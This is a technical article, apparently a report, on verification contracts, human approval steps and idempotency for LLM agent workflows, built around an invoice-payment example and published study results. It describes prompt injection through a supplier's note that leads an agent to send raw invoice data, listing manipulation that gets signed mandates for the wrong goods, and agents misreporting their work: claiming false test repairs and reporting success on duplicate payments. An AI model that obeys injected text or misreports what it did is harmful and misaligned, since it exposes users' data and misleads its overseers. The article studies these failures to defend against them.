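One mathematics problem shows how a test for a specific subtask can help. The agents had to determine whether some value of *x* never solves an equation, whatever the value of *a*. They rearranged the equation to isolate *a*, set the denominator to zero and got *x* = 2 and *x* = −2. But −2 also makes the numerator zero and solves the original equation for every *a*. A general-purpose model checker, given only the latest step, approved both answers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the earlier algebra to the next step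 and written a Python test for that step, which exposed the mistake.

The table gives accuracy on five test sets, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini doing the subtasks. The "general checker" column gives the accuracy of a similar system in which a model judges each output against the subtask's instructions. The last two columns show how often VeriMAP's tests passed a wrong result or blocked a right one.

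| Test set | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Planner with general checker | VeriMAP | Wrong but passed | Right but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on news articles | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| Short programs | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| Harder programs | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% |

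VeriMAP had the highest accuracy on all five sets, although its lead over a single agent on olympiad problems was only 0.4 points. These are 2025 models, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves. The tests helped most on the harder programs, where the general checker passed wrong results 71.6% of the time. Failed tests also helped the planner. Allowing new plans raised VeriMAP's accuracy on those programs from 31.1% to 40.5%, but did not improve the system with the general checker.

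The olympiad row shows the risk of relying on a pass. VeriMAP got 58.8% of those problems wrong, and the 55.4% figure, which appears to be a share of all problems, suggests that nearly all of the wrong answers had passed their tests. This is partly because the system had already retried the answers that failed. Even so, a "verified" olympiad answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

Results also depended on the planner and the kind of test. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. On the news questions, where nearly all the tests consisted of written instructions to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.4% alone but 64.6% as VeriMAP's planner.

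A deeper problem is that when one model writes both the task and the test, the same mistake can appear in both. Suppose a planner wrongly assumes that the company always pays freight on top of the order total. It tells the proposing agent to add freight, and it writes a test that the amount equals the order total plus freight. The agent never saw the original request, so it has no way to catch the error and follows the instruction. The test then passes because it checks only whether the agent followed the plan.

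Models can easily lose the meaning of a requirement when they formalise it. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Writing a Python test is a different task and may be easier, but a test can also run without errors and check the wrong requirement.

A company can reduce this risk by separating the two jobs. Weng and colleagues used models to work out what contracts existing programs needed. They didn't show the code to the model that derived the conditions, because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what it omits. Similarly, a second model could write the tests from the original request without seeing the plan, though it may still miss some of the same things as the planner.

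As with any test suite, the company should also try the planner's tests on work known to be wrong. *Software Delegation Contracts* did this by planting a defect in the code and requiring the agent's new tests to fail on it. If a step runs 10,000 times a month under the same rules, a person can write the contract once, so there is little reason to let a planner improvise it.

### A complete contract for paying an invoice

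This contract covers the hand-over from "propose payment" to "pay". An agent writes the proposal, and an ordinary program makes the payment. The dollar and time limits are illustrative. Above the $556 limit, a clerk's review saves more than it costs, once a ledger match has removed most errors.

| Line | Part | Term | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task and limits | Propose payment of one supplier invoice. Do not combine invoices or alter records. | Prompt, backed by line 2 |
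| 2 | Authority | The agent can read invoices, orders, delivery records and supplier accounts, and submit proposals. Only the payment program can reach the bank. | Capability |
| 3 | Precondition | A human buyer entered the order, and the order is still open. | Code |
| 4 | Precondition | The company has not paid this supplier's invoice number, and no payment for it is in progress. | Code |
| 5 | Precondition | The warehouse has recorded the delivery. | Code |
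| 6 | Postcondition on form | The proposal gives the supplier, invoice number, order number, amount, currency and account in the right format. | Code |
| 7 | Postcondition on meaning | The amount and currency equal the total on the buyer's order. | Code |
| 8 | Postcondition on meaning | The account is the one on file, and somebody has confirmed any change to it by phone. | Code |
| 9 | Postcondition on meaning | The justification describes the records accurately. | Prompt |
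| 10 | Evidence | The proposal identifies the invoice image, order and delivery record, and the payment program opens the originals. | Code |
| 11 | Who accepts | The payment program accepts if lines 3–8 and 10 pass. Above $556, a clerk must also approve. | Code |
| 12 | Time limit | Acceptance lasts 24 hours. The program repeats lines 3–5, 7 and 8 just before instructing the bank. | Code |
| 13 | On failure | No money moves. A clerk receives the proposal, the originals and the number of the failed line. A check that cannot run counts as failed. | Code |

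Suppose the supplier bills $1,200, as in the earlier example. The agents read the invoice correctly on one run, but on another they record $1,600 and attribute the difference to freight.

| Line | Valid proposal: $1,200 | Faulty proposal: $1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One invoice, no changes to records | One invoice, no changes to records |
| 2 | The agent cannot reach the bank | The agent cannot reach the bank |
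| 3 | Pass: the buyer's order is open | Pass: it is the same order |
| 4 | Pass: no earlier payment | Pass: no earlier payment |
| 5 | Pass: the goods arrived | Pass: the goods arrived |
| 6 | Pass: every field is present | Pass: "1600.00" is a valid amount |
| 7 | Pass: $1,200 equals $1,200 | **Fail: $1,600 does not equal $1,200** |
| 8 | Pass: the account matches | Pass: the account matches |
| 9 | "Matches the order" | "Matches the order, including freight" |
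| 10 | Pass: the program opens all three records | Pass: the program opens all three records |
| 11 | The program accepts, and a clerk approves because the amount exceeds $556 | The program rejects |
| 12 | The repeated checks pass, and the program instructs the bank | Does not apply |
| 13 | Does not apply | The clerk sees "line 7", opens the invoice, finds $1,200 and sends it back for a new reading |

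Only line 7 stops the faulty payment, and it works only because the program reads the total from the buyer's order, not from an agent's summary. Line 9 doesn't affect the payment, because the program never uses the agent's explanation to decide whether to pay.

Line 4 can fail when several payments run at once, because two copies of the workflow could both find no earlier payment and both pay. To prevent this, the program has to reserve the supplier and invoice number in a single operation, so that only one copy succeeds. If the bank's reply never arrives, the program should look for the payment in the ledger before sending it again, because the transfer may have succeeded.

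The contract will block some correct payments, such as one with genuine freight charges that the buyer left off the order. It will also pass some wrong ones. If the supplier grants a $50 discount on the invoice and the agent proposes the full $1,200, every line passes. An inflated price also passes if the buyer accepted it when placing the order. Comparing the proposal with an independent reading of the invoice could catch the missed discount, but somebody has to question the order itself to catch the inflated price.

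### Signed mandates for purchases

The invoice contract works inside one company, which controls all the records and programs. When an agent buys from another business, the seller needs proof that the agent has permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this proof through signed digital documents called mandates. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

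AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for that basket. The merchant signs the basket, and both mandates include a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A mandate for one basket therefore fails verification if someone attaches it to a different basket.

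If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it. Otherwise, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which set conditions for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check these against the user's conditions. The open mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use them.

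AP2 puts many of the contract parts into practice:

- **Assurance:** ordinary code must do all the verification, even where a company uses a language model for other work. The screen on which the user gives consent may not depend on a language model at all.
- **Time limit:** an open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows.
- **Evidence:** signed receipts record whether each mandate was accepted, and both sides can use them in a dispute.
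- **Failure:** a failed check produces an error receipt, and the agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one.

A valid set of mandates proves who authorised the purchase, for which basket, and within which stated limits, but not that the user wanted it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, point out that product listings, tool results and messages from other agents all shape the basket before anyone signs it, and the signatures do not protect any of them. An attacker who manipulates a listing can get a properly signed mandate for the wrong goods. The team catalogued 48 threats, rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They used their own test system because no complete public deployment was available.

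The concert example has a milder version of the same problem. A program can easily check the $1,000 limit, but "near the main stage" has to be translated into something like a list of seating sections. If the agent draws up the wrong list and the user approves it without looking closely, every later check will enforce the wrong condition.

Mandates also leave open what happens after payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that AP2 cannot verify the quality of the work, hold the money until delivery, or recover it afterwards. The AP2 specification leaves disputes to others to handle, and it does not yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Under UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, mandates apply only if both the business and the platform declare support for them.

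The invoice company could use this idea by having its buyers sign each order. A $1,600 proposal would then be rejected for exceeding the signed limit of $1,200, and no agent could alter the order unnoticed. But if a clerk read the remark about freight and signed an approval for $1,600, the signature would be valid and the company would still lose $400.

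## How contracts fall short in existing systems

Few agent systems have a written contract like the 13-line one for paying an invoice, but almost all contain checks that cover part of what such a contract would. In the 40 open-source systems they studied, Weng and colleagues found 496 *call sites*, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. The program checked something both before and after the call at 82% of these sites, but it enforced everything the call needed at only 5.3%.

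### Finding checks that aren't there

A missing check leaves no trace in a program, so reading the code can't reveal it. Weng and colleagues needed a standard that did not come from the code, and they used four model agents to produce it and apply it:

1. A specification agent read the code around a call and described the call's purpose, its inputs and the uses of its output. Every statement had to stay true even if developers replaced the prompt, the parser and all the existing checks.
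2. A derivation agent saw only that description. It worked through the ways the call could fail and listed the conditions that would prevent each failure. This list is the *expected contract*.
3. An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the conditions that the program enforced.
4. A comparison agent matched the two lists and gave each expected condition a verdict.

The description of the invoice company's proposing step might be "propose paying a supplier what the company owes, based on an invoice and an order". Even someone who has never seen the program can work out from this that the amount has to match the order.

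The process produced 2,699 expected conditions, typically about four for each task that a call performs. The examples in the table are invented.

| Verdict | Share of expected conditions | What it would mean for an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% | Code compares every amount with the order total |
| Partial | 39% | Code compares the amounts, but only for invoices in dollars |
| Missing | 15% | Nothing compares them |
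| Conflicting | 5% | Code pays the invoice when it can't find an order |
| Misplaced | 4% | The prompt asks for a matching amount, but no code checks it |

The programs therefore failed to meet 63% of the expected conditions, most often because a check covered only some cases. The 5.3% figure largely follows from the 63%, though it sounds worse. If a call has four conditions and each has an independent 37% chance of being met, all four are met about 2% of the time (0.37⁴). The median call site met a third of its conditions, which describes these systems better than the 82% or the 5.3%.

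Programs missed 72% of postconditions, the conditions on the reply, compared with 62% of preconditions and 47% of the conditions on the prompt. They used code for 97% of the conditions they did impose on replies, but much of that code exists to keep the program running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 conditions that extracted or tidied the usable part of a reply and 479 that handled errors or retried the call, but only 114 that compared a value with an allowed list or range.

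Developers protected the riskier calls little better than the others. Of the 917 model outputs, 48% could determine what the program did next or went straight into an interpreter as code. Call sites with such outputs missed 61% of their conditions, compared with 66% elsewhere, and 5.8% of them met their whole contract. In 18 of the 23 systems that allowed a comparison, these call sites were no better protected than the others. Of the conditions that required the highest assurance level, where the agent lacks the capability to do harm, only 25% had it and 40% had just a check in code.

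Deciding which contracts to expect takes judgement, so other analysts might have listed somewhat different conditions. A "partial" verdict can also mean anything from a serious gap to one missed case. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, judging the expected conditions without access to the code. They found 48 descriptions that were not neutral about how the program worked, but excluding them changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. The general finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, because every system had gaps in at least 33% of its expected conditions, and one had gaps in 85%.

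### Checks that look sound

Ten patterns account for 99% of the 1,697 gaps. The most common is a call that runs without a check on its inputs. Others are harder to spot because a check exists and appears to work.

Many programs check the form of a model's reply but not its meaning. The coding agent Codewhale, for example, can run Python code from a reply. It checks that the reply contains code, but not that anyone approved running it.

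Some programs don check whether an action is in the set they allow. In tests of the assistant JARVIS, the program used a tool from outside its list of candidates in all five runs. The model had made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue of tools, and the program accepted them. The error occurred without an attacker, and checking the identifiers against the list of candidates would have caught it every time.

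A check can also fail open unintentionally. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model can return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the code's six exit paths let the action go ahead. Two later guards would block the action if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead.

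Finally, a check may cover only the main path. SWE-agent, which repairs software, limits the model to one action per reply only when the reply arrives as a function call. *Agentproof*, which searches for routes around a human step, would probably miss this kind of gap because the paths for function calls and other reply formats both lie inside a single step of the workflow.

### Which gaps do harm

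A gap matters at run time only if a bad reply can pass through it and reach code that acts on it. Weng and colleagues traced the gaps by hand and screened out 1,407 of the 1,697, or 83%, as posing no runtime threat:

- 716 arose before the model had replied.
- 303 involved bad values that other checks or validators stopped.
- 137 involved values that never reached security-relevant code.
- 132 could only make a run fail or its output worse.
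- 84 needed non-default settings or lay in unused code.

The remaining 35 fell under smaller categories. So the 63% figure is a poor measure of danger. But the security review covered unauthorised actions, injected content and loss of service. The mistaken $1,600 payment goes to the right supplier through the proper program, so it might have counted only as worse output. A company whose main risk is ordinary error may find that far more than 17% of its gaps matter.

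Weng and colleagues found that enforcing the missing condition would block or narrow the path to harm for 114 of the 290 gaps that remained after screening.

| Pattern | All gaps | Gaps where enforcing the condition would block or narrow a harmful path |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't compare the action with the allowed set | 138 | 23 |
| Check covers only one path | 101 | 23 |
| Program doesn't check the reply's content | 253 | 20 |
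| Program checks only part of the reply's format | 249 | 11 |
| Program doesn't check inputs before the call | 330 | 3 |
| Check fails open | 146 | 1 |

Comparing actions with the allowed set and extending checks to every path would address 46 of the 114, although these two patterns make up only 14% of all gaps. These fixes are a good starting point for a team with little time. The low number for checks that fail open understates the risk to a payment workflow. If an outage of the order database let every proposal through unchecked, the company would lose money without any attacker or unauthorised action.

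The 114 gaps came from 60 distinct faults, and 38 of these took effect in runtime tests. In one system, a policy check rejected the action every time, but the code that carried out the action never read the result. Of the 22 faults that did not take effect, 15 stayed harmless because the model or a safety mechanism around it did not produce the harmful value. Nearly all the tests used the same model, so changing models could expose some of those faults without any change to the program.

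Enforcing the missing condition in code stopped all 38 triggered faults. The patches, which ranged from 1 to 366 lines, closed 23 of the faults completely. The other 15 remained partly open, in some cases because the remaining decision required a judgement about meaning that can't be made with a fixed pattern. Prompt changes that only labelled outside text as untrusted were less dependable. Of the three that the researchers compared, one removed the unwanted effect, one changed nothing, and one was tested where the unwanted effect didn't occur even without the change.

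Weng and colleagues wrote the patches for faults they already knew about, which is easier than preventing unknown ones. The existing unit tests could run for 19 of the patched faults and passed for all 19, but nobody measured how many legitimate actions the new checks would block in daily use.

### What an explicit contract changes

These 40 systems mostly had checks that developers had added piece by piece. *Software Delegation Contracts* tested what changes when a person writes the contract and gives it to the agent with the task. Vincent Schmalbach, an independent researcher, built a web service of about 600 lines and set ten tasks, such as fixing a bug, adding a missing test or correcting the documentation. Two models did each task both from an ordinary request and from an explicit contract with the same information. The ordinary requests were as good as a competent colleague's.

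The experiment had 64 runs, including 30 matched pairs and four runs with a longer evidence template. Programs hidden from the agents tested the results. Three model reviewers scored each run without knowing whether the agent had received a contract.

| Measure | Ordinary request | Explicit contract |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the hidden checks | All | All |
| Evidence score, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
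| Reports that gave a reason for each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that stated known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

Every run was correct even without the contract, so the contract made no difference to correctness. It raised the evidence score by 0.83 points on average, improving it in 22 of the 30 pairs and lowering it in none. Agents used 13% more tokens and took 38% more time with the contract. The score rose more for the weaker model (1.00 point) than for the stronger one (0.75), probably because the stronger model already wrote better reports.

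Part of this gain was almost guaranteed, because the contract required agents to list changed files, test results and limitations, and reviewers credited those same items in their notes. The experiment shows that agents supply the evidence a contract requires, which is useful when they would otherwise leave it out. It can't show that the evidence helps reviewers catch wrong results, because none of the results were wrong. The reviewers' decisions to accept or reject the work barely changed.

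One small incident suggests that reviewers don't always use the information they receive. An agent working from an ordinary request reported repairing four failing tests, when only two had been failing. One of the three reviewers did not notice the discrepancy.

The reviewers were also models from the same family as the agents, so they may have been biased toward the agents' style of report. An AI assistant from that family ran the experiment and drafted the paper. No agent went outside its permitted files under either condition, so the experiment couldn't show whether a contract restrains an agent that otherwise would. It also didn't measure review time. The extra 12.5 seconds would be well worthwhile if it made a clerk's three-minute review shorter or more accurate, but testing that would require people and tasks hard enough for agents to fail.

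### Missing and mistaken verification

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures from 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the failures, and incorrect verification another 9.1%. The gap between form and meaning also appears when an agent does the checking. In one example from the paper, a verifying agent approved a chess program after superficial checks, without testing it against the rules of chess.

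The models in that study are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora et al., 2026) reports identical percentages for its own runs, so these probably come from the earlier study and don't confirm it. That paper's comparison of failed and successful runs is more useful. The agents had to find the cause of a computer system outage from logs, alerts and measurements. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha et al., 2026) describes 310 such runs and reports each model's average recall, the share of the true causes it found.

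| Model | Average recall | Incorrect verification in failed runs | Incorrect verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification separated failure from success more clearly than any other type of fault. Repeated steps were common in both failures and successes, so an agent that queries the same log twice will not necessarily fail. Part of the difference in verification may come from the labels, though, because an agent that declares a wrong diagnosis verified has by definition verified incorrectly.

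Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but they also list it among the faults that don't always make a run fail. A bad check does no damage when the work is already right, and half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained an incorrect verification. A team that looks only at successful runs could therefore keep using a check that doesn't work. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as an alert that has cleared, before an agent can end a task, rather than relying on the agent's claim that the task is done.

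Finding an error is also not enough if the workflow continues despite it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks and found that failures were concentrated in the stage where agents check their own work. The five most frequent of its 45 failure patterns included letting a critical flaw through (502 cases) and leaving contrary evidence unaddressed (486 cases). Engineering problems such as crashes made up a small share of the total. Wu documented 22 incidents in eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that had thousands of tests. These included at least 28 instances of a failure whose error signal never reached a person in a form they could act on.

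Adding more agents does not reliably reduce failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones, in which agents read one another's answers and revised their own. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, but a mistaken view of the question persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The agents were open models, some of them small, and a 36.4% failure rate is still high, but the result suggests that money is better spent on access to records than on more agents.

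A company can't use these percentages to predict how often its own workflow will fail. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared 397 failures from the research literature with 1,196 from the software site GitHub. It warns that differences between the two may reflect which failures are visible in each source rather than how common those failures are.

### Testing whether a contract is adequate

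Counting checks would have given most of Weng and colleagues' call sites a good grade. A better test looks for specific errors that the contract should stop. A team can put five questions to each consequential step:

1. **Does the contract cover what the step must guarantee?** Someone who hasn't seen the code or the existing checks writes down the necessary conditions from the step's purpose. Any condition that the contract lacks is a gap.
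2. **Does each condition stop an error made for it?** The team plants an output that breaks only that condition. It also tries an unusual but correct output, which should pass.
3. **Does the action wait when the check breaks?** The team disconnects the database, lets a request time out, and sends an empty or unexpected reply.
4. **Does the check run on every path?** The team repeats the planted errors for urgent cases, retries and every format the program accepts.
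5. **Does a rejection stop the action?** The team looks for the effect itself, such as a transfer in a test bank account, because a log entry that says "denied" doesn't prove that nothing happened.

The article-writing system STORM would fail the third question. It prompts a model to judge whether a topic is suitable and to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The code checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. Testing only the two expected replies would miss this fault, but adding one unexpected reply would expose it.

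A check written in code usually needs only one planted error per condition and path, because the same input gives the same result. A model judge needs many trials, and the team should repeat them when it changes the model. If there are too many steps to test at once, the team should start with those that can move money, delete data or run code.

The invoice company's 13-line contract fails the first question. Someone who knew only that the step should pay "what the company owes" would probably require that the payment not exceed what the supplier billed, but the contract has no such condition. Adding it would fix the omission that led to the missed $50 discount, and a test invoice with a discount would show whether the new condition works.

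## Running a human approval step

In the invoice company's contract, any payment above $556 needs a clerk's approval, even after the automatic checks have passed. The contract doesn't specify what the clerk sees, how the program makes sure it pays exactly what the clerk approved, or what happens if the clerk never answers. A complete approval step has seven parts:

1. **Stop** the workflow before the payment.
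2. **Save** the proposal and its evidence.
3. **Show** the clerk the exact payment and the records behind it.
4. **Record** the decision, who made it and what they saw.
5. **Check again** that the conditions still hold.
6. **Act** once.
7. **Log** what happened.

Approval steps are rare in published workflows. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting blocks on a screen. Only 167 of them (2.8%) required human approval between a model's output and an outside action. Many public workflows are demonstrations, so companies' private ones may differ.

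### Stopping, saving and restarting

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide by the search and monitoring software company Elastic, recommends pausing immediately before the first step that increases the impact. Pausing earlier interrupts people before the evidence is ready, and pausing later means they are approving something that has already happened. In the invoice workflow, the pause belongs after the ledger match and before the bank instruction.

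Approval may take days, so the workflow's state has to survive a restart. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes doing this with a function named `waitForApproval`, which lets the workflow wait for months without keeping the agent running. AWS recommends storing the full context, including the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the possible consequences, before notifying the reviewer. The reviewer should then open that context in the same authenticated screen where they approve or reject.

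Resuming a workflow after an approval can cause errors. In LangGraph, according to its maker LangChain, a step that pauses for approval starts again from its beginning when it resumes. If the step emails a supplier and then pauses, the supplier gets a second email after the approval. Developers in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* describe avoiding this by putting everything before the pause into a separate step.

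Other platforms handle the restart themselves. Cloudflare's Code Mode, for agents that write code to call their tools, reruns the same code but takes the results of completed calls from a log. Conductor, a workflow engine, resumes the agent's original run by its ID, so the agent can't plan a different action after the approval.

### What the reviewer sees

Elastic lists five questions that a request should answer. The table applies them to a payment that passes every automatic check in the contract but is wrong because the agent missed a $50 discount on the invoice.

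| Question | Vague request | Usable request |
|---|---|---|
| What am I deciding? | "Approve this supplier payment?" | Whether to pay the supplier $1,200 |
| What supports it? | "Matches the order" | The order for $1,200, the delivery record, and the invoice image, which shows $1,150 |
| Which target and details? | Not given | Account number, invoice number and order number |
| What will the effect be? | Not given | $1,200 leaves today, and only the supplier can return it |
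| What if I decline or do nothing? | Not given | No money moves, and the request expires after 24 hours |

Only the second request gives the clerk a chance to notice the discount.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

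| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

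Showing the real arguments helped, but the approver still couldn't tell from them where the contents of report.csv had come from. The final screen included a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This statement came from a program that recorded the agent's tool calls, so it didn't depend on the agent's own account.

The last screen's advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Only 20 people used each screen, and reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may behave differently.

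Cloudflare also advises showing all the arguments, but its sample code for a list of pending approvals uses a placeholder amount of zero. If a developer copied the code without replacing the placeholder, clerks would see the heading "$0" on every expense, above a message with the real amount.

### Who may approve

The maker–checker rule must also cover the people who build the workflow. In Langdock's *Human in the Loop*, anyone who can edit a workflow can also approve its paused runs, and the suggested uses include paying invoices. An employee could therefore change the payment workflow and then approve the payments it proposes. The invoice company should separate permission to edit from permission to approve, and should also exclude the buyer who placed the order from approving the payment.

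The company also has to know who approved an action. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* describes approval links that people can use without signing in. Each link works once and soon expires, but anyone who is forwarded the message could use it first. Elastic warns against using these links for destructive or hard-to-reverse workflows, which would include payments.

For the largest payments, a company can require two approvals. Cloudflare's sample code for this rejects a second approval from the same user. That protects against one careless or dishonest clerk only if the program takes each user's identity from the login. In Cloudflare's simpler example, the approve button sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks it.

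### Tying the approval to the action

Suppose a clerk approves a payment of $1,200, and the agent then changes the proposal to $1,600. If the program stores only "approved", it will pay $1,600.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approval record that covers one exact action. The record contains a hash of the approved item, the evidence the reviewer saw, and the version of the approval rules. A separate program holds the only credential for the action. Before acting, it checks that the item's hash and the rules are unchanged and that the workflow passed through the required approval. Any change after the approval makes the record invalid. If the reviewer corrects the item, the record covers the corrected version.

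Who holds the credential matters as much as the record. Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the login that merged it. Now an agent may hold that login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge without waiting for approval. In the invoice workflow, only the payment program can reach the bank, so the agent can't bypass approval this way.

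Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their path check on 999 artificial workflows, and it made no errors. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare the design with a company's existing approval system, so how much it would improve on one is unknown.

The public cases also show the risk of reusing approvals. In code review, reusing approvals for exact repeats of earlier cases would have saved only 0.9% of reviews. In translation, an additional rule let short, apparently low-risk passages skip review, but for about 63% of these extra passages, the recorded human decision differed from the rule's result. Some of those differences may have been matters of taste, but the rule was clearly too broad.

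A matching hash proves only that the proposal is unchanged. The buyer may have cancelled the order in the meantime, or another clerk may have paid the invoice by hand, so the contract requires the program to repeat its checks just before it instructs the bank.

### Rejection, silence and time limits

n8n's guide to human oversight uses three branches: approved, rejected and timed out. Sarvia, in *Production AI Playbook*, published a working example. A model improves a piece of writing, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer by Slack or email. Approval leads to publication, rejection leads to a separate branch, and silence sends the case to a manager.

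The third branch, which handles timeouts, is easy to get wrong. When the time limit passes, n8n continues the workflow without any approval data, so the next block must first check whether anyone has answered. Under the rule "if rejected, stop; otherwise publish", the workflow would treat every unanswered request as approved and publish.

Some platforms have a setting for what happens when an approval request times out. In Agno, a framework for building agents, the step can be approved, skipped or cancelled. Agno's example is a step that deletes old records, which is sensibly set to be skipped. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* instead ends the workflow with a timeout result.

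| Platform | Time limit in its documentation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 7 days, with a reminder after 4 hours and escalation after 24 | The example reports an error and stops |
| n8n | 2–4 hours for routine decisions, 24 for strategic ones | The workflow continues without an answer, and the developer must route it |
| Elastic | None by default; 30 minutes in the example | Elastic advises testing this on the installed version |
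| Temporal | 5 minutes | The workflow ends with a timeout result |
| Agno | 10 seconds in the example | The step runs, the workflow skips it, or the whole workflow stops |

If nobody answers a payment request, the program should not send the money. Escalation also needs an end point, because the manager may not answer either. The invoice company could remind the clerk after four working hours, ask a second clerk after eight, and then let the request expire. The limits should be in working hours because a four-hour limit on a request sent at 5 p.m. would otherwise pass before anyone saw it. If the supplier still needs the money after the request expires, the program should create a new one from current records.

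The company needs a separate limit on how long an approval stays valid after a clerk gives it. Elastic bases its limits on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Redirecting traffic during an outage may need a decision within minutes, while approval for maintenance may stay valid for hours.

A rejection should close the request and record the reason. Any corrected payment needs a new request that shows the earlier rejection. Otherwise an agent could keep resubmitting the same payment until a less careful clerk approved it. Sometimes reviewers need more options than approve or reject. In one public invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues describe, the reviewer of an ambiguous invoice can record it as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

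### Paying only once

If the bank's reply never arrives, the contract requires the program to check the ledger before sending the payment again. This prevents a duplicate payment if only the reply was lost. But if the first instruction is still on its way, the ledger won't show the payment yet, so the program sends a second instruction and the bank carries out both.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action after getting no reply, using 25,930 runs with simulated services. When only the reply was lost, six leading models first checked whether the action had gone through, so they repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Li also proved that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates unless the client knows the longest possible delay. Where delays varied widely, waiting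 up to an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, a request key that stops a restored agent from repeating a payment. With keys available for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. An agent's own report is not a safeguard, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

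The payment program should therefore create the key, and the bank has to support it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its details and a time window. A program that uses this method should save the key with the approval, since recalculating it after a restart could give a different key if the time window has changed.

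*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) points out that comparing new actions with a list of past ones misses a wrong action the first time it happens and can block a legitimate repeat, such as payment for a second $1,200 delivery from the same supplier. Including the invoice number in the comparison distinguishes a legitimate repeat from a duplicate, but only the earlier checks can stop a wrong first payment.

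Agents may also fail to carry out approved work. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of the 300 actions that users had denied, but completed only 293 of the 300 that users had approved. One agent cancelled an item, then asked again about another action that the user had already approved. The invoice company avoids this problem by having an ordinary program make the payment.

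### What the log reveals

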